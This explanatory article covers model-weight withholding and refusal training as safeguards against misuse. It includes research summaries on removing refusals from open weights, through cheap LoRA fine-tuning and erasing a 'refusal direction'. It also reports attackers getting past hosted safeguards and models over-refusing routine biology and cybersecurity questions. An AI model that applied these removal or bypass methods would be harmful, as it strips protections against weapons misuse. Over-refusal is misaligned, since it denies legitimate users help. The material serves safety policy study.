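# Withholding model weights and training models to refuse as safeguards against misuse

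## Model weights, refusals and misuse

Companies that develop advanced AI models try to keep criminals, terrorists and other dangerous people from misusing them. Two of their main safeguards are withholding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and training the model to refuse harmful requests. When the weights are withheld, outsiders can use the model only through a service the developer runs. Many developers use both safeguards. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which helps researchers and small companies a great deal. Publishing gives up the first safeguard and badly weakens the second, because anyone who has the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing.

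### Weights, running and fine-tuning

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by a vast number of connections. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main training run of a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all of that money goes into finding the right weights, which are stored in a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing.

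Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing an input such as a question through the network to get an output, without changing the weights. One run takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training does, though the largest models still need powerful hardware.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model meant to help radiologists. Developers use the same kind of training to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse. Refusals therefore depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, not on a separate, protected component, and anyone who can keep training the model can change those weights.

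A model is also only part of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Someone who obtained the weights would have the models but not these other components.

### What the user receives

Developers can share a model in many ways. The table follows the range of options that Bengio and colleagues set out.

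| Form of access | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; outsiders cannot use the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Outputs, through an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Outputs, which the user's own software can request | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning service | A customised version, which the developer still hosts | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
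| Open weights | The model itself, as files to run and change | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | The model and the means of studying how its makers built it | BigScience's BLOOM |

In the first four rows the model is closed, meaning that the files never leave the developer's control. The fine-tuning service still lets customers change how the model behaves. The developer can inspect the training examples and reject a job, but fine-tuning services are a known weak point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers used such services to bring out harmful behaviour.

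Developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training code and data private, and some licences restrict use. The term "open source", which people often apply to any downloadable model, therefore usually overstates what the developer has shared. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

Under staged access, a developer offers a model first, or only, to users it has vetted. Google DeepMind, for example, has limited AlphaProteo, a system that designs new proteins, to selected researchers. Vetted users may receive only a login, not the weights. The developer can then gradually add users, watch for unexpected uses, and stop at any point before it publishes the weights.

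### Rogue actors and the harms at issue

Rogue actors in this debate are people and groups outside lawful control, such as fraud gangs, terrorist cells and lone attackers with a grudge. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also include small pariah states. They distinguish rogue actors from great powers because deterrence works on great powers but may not work on rogue actors. A great power has a lot to lose, so its rivals can influence its intentions with threats. Rogue actors are less predictable, which leaves the option of limiting their capabilities.

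A major state can also train its own models or use spies to steal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could secure their weights against a superpower without crippling their own research. They would accept security that stops well-resourced terrorists, as well as insiders who might leak the weights out of conviction. Withholding weights is therefore most effective against people who could neither build nor steal a comparable model. This distinction is not sharp, since developers have caught state-linked groups using commercial AI services to support cyberattacks.

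The strength of the evidence depends on the harm. Fraud using AI is already well documented. Scammers clone voices and faces, and Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, as well as ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. AI is also already used to make sexual abuse imagery. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There are no good figures on how often either harm occurs overall, partly because victims are reluctant to come forward.

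Attackers also use AI in real cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made tools to people who lack the skill to build their own. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The larger fear is an attack on power grids or water systems, whose operators may leave old software unpatched for years.

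Most of the concern over biological and chemical weapons is about what could happen. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise but still killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with an expert adviser on call might do much more harm. AI models have become much closer to such an adviser, at least on tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols.

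Terrorism is more a motive for such attacks than a separate kind of harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a credible concern. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that advanced capabilities may let novices misuse AI in fields from fraud to biotechnology. Lopez Conte (2026) argues in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy has not yet caught up with the spread of open models among malicious groups.

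### Uplift

How much concern a model warrants depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. Even an alarming recipe gives no uplift if anyone can find it with a search engine.

To measure uplift, researchers give two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only, say, the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well they do. This is hard to measure properly for weapons because nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Researchers instead use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The results available to Bengio and colleagues in early 2026 were mixed. Earlier studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, who may not have been typical, and tested models that were soon out of date. In a more recent study, models without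 the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-ins for acquiring a bioweapon.

Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A model might save an expert a few weeks, or get a novice past a step that would otherwise have ended the project. Researchers still disagree about which of these matters more. Good advice doesn't supply equipment or regulated materials, and some experts think the difficulty of getting them would still stop most novices. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk a new release adds beyond that of the models and tools already in circulation, and it is central to arguments over open release.

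### Capability and willingness

The help a rogue actor can get from a model depends on what the model can do and on its tendency to comply with or decline requests. People call this tendency the model's willingness, though the word needn't imply that the model wants anything.

A model's willingness to answer a question can easily differ from its ability to answer it well. A strong model may decline a question about nerve agents because its developer trained it to, even though its weights still contain everything needed for a good answer. A weak model may answer the same question but get the chemistry wrong. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether the model could have given a dangerous answer.

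Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of its capability intact. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once the model has learned it. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to find out what the model could do without its refusals. OpenAI tried to do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

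### One request, two routes

Suppose that someone wants help growing a dangerous virus, and tries a hosted model first.

The first obstacle to misuse is the need for an account, for which the provider can require proof of identity. The provider can also reserve sensitive biology for verified researchers, which is useful because a virologist may have good reasons to ask the same question as an attacker. A separate program, the input filter, then checks the request for dangerous subjects and can block it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. If the model answers, an output filter can withhold the answer. Even a successful attempt leaves a record, so the provider may spot a pattern over several conversations, close the account, and fix the weakness for every user at once.

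Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs to get new code that evades antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues observe that the provider can easily disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account.

Attackers can get past each of these layers. In tests covered by the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Both figures can be right because the systems and the attackers differ. At least on a hosted service, each failed attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

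When the same person downloads an open-weight model, no provider checks who they are. The developer may have published filters with the weights, but these are separate programs on the user's own machine, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Without the filters, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse. The user can reword the request as many times as they like without being monitored, or fine-tune the refusals away. They can also find a stripped model, a copy from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one such copy can reach many users. If the model answers the request, no output filter catches the answer and there is no account to close.

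Some obstacles remain. The largest models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. A user without the hardware could rent a copy from a hosting company, but the company can add its own filters and bans. Either way, the attacker still has to do the laboratory work and may have to get an order past a DNA supplier that screens for known pathogens.

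When a model is hosted, its refusals are one of several safeguards, and the provider's control of the weights protects them from tampering. In a downloaded copy, refusals are the only safeguard inside the software, and the user can remove them. Withholding weights also depends on refusals to prevent misuse, though less strictly. If a developer guards its weights closely but serves a model that never refuses, users can get harmful help without needing the weights. Filters and account bans could partly make up for the missing refusals. A released model has no such additional protection, unless it never contained the dangerous knowledge.

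Theft would also put a closed model on the second route. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why release is one-way

Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as "one-directional". A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take them back once they are published.

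Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues later found was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single hosting site. If a comparable fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to. Users who liked the fault would have a reason to keep the old copy.

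Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but motivated users can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

In their summary of open-weight risk, Bengio and colleagues emphasize that release is irreversible, safeguards are easier to remove, and use is harder to monitor. They also note that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, and that attackers can study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits of open release may well outweigh the added risk. But they consider it an open question how well technical defences against the misuse of open-weight models work in practice.

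A developer cannot take back published weights, so it has to judge the danger with what it knows on the day of release, and that knowledge can be wrong. Outside groups have reportedly built software around some models that drew out more hacking ability than tests before release had found. When that happens with a closed model, the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but it cannot stop people who have a copy of published weights from using the extra ability.

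## How models are trained to refuse, and how well it works

After its main training run, a language model can predict text but has no particular tendency to refuse. If someone asks it about bomb-making, it may produce an answer, more questions or a scene from a thriller, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training data. Developers add refusals afterwards by fine-tuning. Most use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, and refusal training still follows the same outline.

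### A policy and example answers

The developer first writes a policy that divides sensitive requests into categories, such as weapons, hate speech and private data, and defines what the model may provide in each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes the policy on wrongdoing that the company used for its earlier models. If a prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to asking, the model had to refuse outright.

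People then write example answers that follow the policy, helping with ordinary requests and refusing forbidden ones. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples so that its answers resemble them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

OpenAI did not focus on refusals in that project. During training, it had the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and it left the harder design decisions for later. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic pursued helpfulness and harmlessness together in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's workers judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For the harmlessness judgments, they tried to provoke the model into giving bad answers.

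### Comparisons and the reward model

People can compare answers a model has already produced more quickly than they can write example answers, and nobody could write one for every possible request. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.

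A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose someone asks for help with a poison, and the reward model scores a refusal 2 and a compliant answer 0. The difference is 2, so the probability that a person prefers the refusal is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88, which is odds of a little over 7 to 1. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same result because only the gap between the scores matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

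Training compares these probabilities with the labellers' choices. The penalty for each pair, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. In the poison example, if the labeller chose the refusal, the loss is only about 0.13 and the weights barely change. If the labeller chose the compliant answer, which the reward model had given a probability of just 0.12, the loss is about 2.13 and the weights change much more. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores reflect the labellers' preferences fairly well, even on prompts that no labeller saw.

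But the scores can't be better than the judgments they are based on. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Labellers can also share a bias, which the model then learns. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

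### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the last stage, the model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read the answers, which makes this stage fast but also lets the model learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. For instance, if the reward model slightly overrates refusals, a model trained hard enough to maximize its score could end up refusing almost everything.

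Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model in training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the starting model is most often one already trained to follow instructions, and it stays fixed during this stage.

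How often the trained model refuses depends strongly on β. Suppose the poison question has only two possible answers, a refusal that scores 2 and a compliant answer that scores 0, and the starting model refuses 10% of the time. The expression above is then highest when training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(2/β). At that point, the model refuses about 45% of the time if β is 1, 86% if β is 0.5, and 23% if β is 2. To get reliable refusals, a developer needs either a weak penalty (a small β) or a reward model that scores the refusal far above the compliant answer.

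The penalty also helps preserve the knowledge needed to answer refused requests, which is partly why refusal training is so easy to undo once someone else has the weights.

### Written principles and reasoning about the policy

To get rid of the evasiveness, Bai and colleagues replaced the human judgments of harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommended a made-up app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the final versions.

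They also automated the comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human judgments of helpfulness to train a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to the ones Anthropic had trained on human judgments of harm. The workers were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which counted against the older assistants, but evasiveness was the problem the researchers had set out to fix. The method also makes the rules easy to inspect and change, whereas nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of human judgments. The researchers admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

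The constitution determines which answers earn a reward, but the model has to infer the rules from the results. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as a weakness of earlier methods, along with requiring models to answer instantly. OpenAI instead teaches the text of the policy itself to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety examples. It then puts the relevant part of the policy before each sensitive prompt and has the model reason about it and answer. A second model that can read the policy discards bad results. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that also has access to the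 policy. In OpenAI's tests, o1 refused more of the malicious prompts than GPT-4o and fewer of the harmless ones that merely look dangerous, although improving one of these measures usually worsens the other.

### Dual-use requests

Better training can make a model follow its policy more closely, but the policy must still specify how to handle dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. A security engineer and a criminal hacker may ask exactly the same question about whether a flaw in a program is exploitable, and the model usually has only the text of the question to tell them apart.

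OpenAI first asked InstructGPT's labellers to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the label because it required them to speculate too much about what people would do with the text. The labellers instead marked more specific things, such as violent content.

If a model can only answer or refuse, a stricter policy helps fewer attackers but also turns away more people with legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Attackers are presumably a tiny share of the people who ask about most sensitive subjects, so nearly everyone affected by a stricter policy is a student, a professional or someone who is curious. That may be acceptable for questions about making a virus more contagious, where one successful attacker could kill a great many people, but it is much harder to justify for questions about picking locks.

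Refusals can greatly hinder legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals to nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Filters around the model caused this more than its training did, but the effect on a biologist with a routine question is the same either way.

Developers tried to get around the dilemma by having the model judge the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues showed why this works badly by giving OpenAI's o3 two prompts about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model refused that one and answered the other in full. It had been trained to recognise bad requests, and it gave too little weight to what its answer would let somebody do.

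### From refusals to partial answers

In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a training method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, which bases rewards on the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full. If a subject is sensitive but not forbidden, it learns to give general information without operational details. When it can't safely help even in part, it learns to decline, briefly explain why and suggest something else.

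In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores in this example are made up. A complete answer to a dangerous question might earn 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might earn 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous part and suggests a safer way to reach the user's goal might earn 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can without breaking the policy. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model won't go further.

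OpenAI rewrote its policy to match. The test is now whether an answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user can get a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not detailed instructions. The policy still considers intent. When a user openly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even information it would give to anyone else.

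Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 real prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal acts. It was also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other respects, the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method itself.

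The severity of the unsafe answers is the most useful result for judging the risk of misuse. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's policy-breaking answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An AI model graded these answers, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on a separate set of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and more often found GPT-5 the more helpful of the two.

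*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explaining refusals and offering safer alternatives, and proposes a way to make a model's refusals more constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results for biology separately. The test prompts come from artificial examples, deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and real use. The results are for the model alone, without OpenAI's external filters and monitoring.

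| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe responses | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe responses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe responses to the severe prompts fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. For biology this looks like a good trade, but hundreds of millions of people use the model, so refusing even a small percentage of scientists' questions means refusing a lot of them.

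OpenAI also no longer uses the same boundary for every user. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious setting, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. In cybersecurity, the model under this setting refuses most of the dual-use help that other users can get. This eases the dual-use problem because the decision to refuse can depend on information about the user that isn't in the question. Only a company that hosts the model has that information.

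Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how its models behaved as coding agents that write and run software for the user. The company tested 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, running each ten times. Without the additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. The earlier Claude Opus 5 helped with more of the legitimate requests, 99.7%, but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones. The tradeoff varies between models. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Mythos 5 helped with more of the legitimate ones.

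Models are less reliable in long conversations. The new model gave a harmless response to 99.9% of single prompts about child safety, but in conversations of several turns it responded appropriately 84% of the time. That rose to 100% in Anthropic's consumer app, where every conversation includes a standing set of instructions. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic exercise.

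The same document describes a partial answer that worked. A user asked for a novel scene in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about where to vote. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Developers choose the questions and grading rules for their own system cards. Outside testers have got much worse results, partly because they tested many more companies' models. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight of ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, and Perplexity assisted in all of its responses. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public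 Acts of Violence* cautions that the findings look limited in scope and statistical rigour.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies and governments, ran a broader pilot test and released the results in July 2026. Its director, Adam Hadley, described them in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranging from small models to the flagships of companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single question with no follow-up, and the testers wrote it in three versions. The user declared a wish to cause harm in one, gave no purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third.

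The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses began like refusals, warning that the request was dangerous, but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The testers ran equivalent searches and graded the responses against what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that a person could act on.

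The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same technical requests gave research as the purpose. Developers would want some increase, since real researchers do ask about terrorism, but the models had no way to check the claim. This is the same weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in o3, shown here on a larger scale and across many developers. The 17% compliance rate is harder to excuse, because those users had announced a harmful purpose.

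Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives. They refused only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons, and obtaining firearms, according to Tech Against Terrorism's press release for the pilot, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes these differences to developers training their models on the questions they expected people to ask. That seems plausible, because example refusals and comparisons teach a model most about requests that resemble them.

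Open-weight models with their refusals intact were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest among those with their safety training in place.

These figures come from a first attempt and have clear limits. One organisation designed the questions, graded the answers and published the results, and it has a policy case to make with them. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list (the press release counts 151), in English and in text only. The sample of models leans towards open-weight ones and includes small ones, so the averages don't describe what a typical user of a leading service would get. Hadley regards every figure as a lower bound, because real users can ask again after a refusal. This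 is reasonable for the models and subjects he tested, but the other 126 kinds of misuse might not produce equally bad results.

The averages also include two stripped models that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving these two out would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%.

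## How easily refusals are removed from released weights

The two stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which complied with nearly all requests, were originally ordinary open-weight models that refused harmful requests. Somebody then changed their weights to remove the refusals. People do this by retraining the weights on new examples or editing them directly. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much effort this takes, how many refusals survive, and how much of the model's ability remains.

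### The early results

Two papers from October 2023 showed that weakening a model's refusals took little effort. In one of them, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a service. A few harmful examples were enough to weaken the refusals, according to a short survey of this research in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Qi and colleagues warned that even a model that refused impeccably at release might not do so after a customer fine-tuned it.

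In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training with a single graphics processor (GPU) and a budget of under $200. Meta had invested heavily in the model's safety, with extensive adversarial testing and reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the researchers' fine-tuning, the largest version, with 70 billion weights, refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard test sets and kept its abilities on two general tests. The method also worked on the two smaller versions and on a model from the French company Mistral. The $200 doesn't include the researchers' skill and time, but even a generous allowance for those would be tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

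*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a way to remove refusals without any training. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes afresh for every input. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text or of the coming answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that corresponds to refusing in each chat model they studied. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but when the researchers erased this direction from the activations, refusals dropped and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. The erasure can be made permanent by editing the weights.

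Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported that removing the safeguards of open-weight models used to take time and deep expertise, but had become far more accessible and popular in the preceding months.

### Why removal is cheap

Casper and colleagues note that a model picks up most of its knowledge in its main training run, from trillions of words and word fragments. Refusal training comes later and is tiny by comparison. It only changes whether the model answers a request or refuses it. The model could already write either response, so refusal training doesn't have to teach it anything about poisons or viruses.

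Suppose a raw model answers a question about a poison 90% of the time, and refusal training reduces this to 1%. The model can still produce the answer, so someone who fine-tunes it only has to make that answer likely again, which requires no knowledge of toxicology. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also attributes the low cost of removal to the capabilities staying in the weights. The penalty for drift keeps the model close to its starting point, which also leaves an attacker with less to undo.

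The best direct evidence that the knowledge survives refusal training comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group. The researchers gave models harmless multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, before and after removing the models' refusals. They measured the probability each model gave to each of the four answer letters, which provided an answer even when the model would have refused to write one. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy. The original models therefore contained about as much of this knowledge as the modified ones, and refusal training had only stopped them from revealing it.

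Recognising a harmful request also seems to be a separate process from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), which studies model safety in many languages, describes earlier work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. A model can answer a request even when its activations mark it as harmful. An attacker therefore only has to break the link between recognising harm and refusing.

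Later research has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, some on safety grounds and others because the request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although those related to safety were closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing the model along any of these directions produced much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core, with smaller components that affect the style of each refusal. A shared core would explain why one edit can disable refusals on many subjects. However, parts of the refusal mechanism remained after the researchers erased a direction, so a simple edit may not remove it completely.

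### The safety gap

Removing refusals matters more for a capable model than for a weak one. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but complies with only 5% of requests. If compliance is independent of ability, the model gives useful help on 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, of the tasks. If someone then removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the same abilities let it give useful help on 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%.

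The assumption that compliance is unrelated to ability makes little difference here. The original model completes at most 5% of the tasks, and none if it complies only on those it can't do. The stripped model completes at least 55%, even if all its remaining refusals are on tasks it could have done. So the increase is at least 50 percentage points.

Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the safety gap. They measured it in five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured knowledge with the multiple-choice questions. To measure compliance, they had one AI model write more than 1,100 dangerous questions, 283 of them on biological weapons, and another judge whether each response complied. They then multiplied the two figures, as in the example above.

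On the biology questions, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but with up to 95% after their refusals were removed. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time after removal, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 52% and 81%.

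Those figures understate the gap in knowledge between the models, because guessing among four answers gets 25% right on average. After the usual correction for guessing, the smallest model answered about 40% of the questions from knowledge and the largest about 80%.

With their refusals in place, all the models scored below 5% on the combined measure regardless of size, except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the others. Better refusals offset the larger models' greater knowledge until the refusals were removed, so a developer that tested only the finished models could conclude that the larger ones were no more dangerous.

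The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, but they point out that two families are too few to establish a general rule. Neither family had safeguards designed to resist this kind of tampering.

### The study of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest systematic comparison so far, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of change, some made without harmful intent. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different tests and different attacks.

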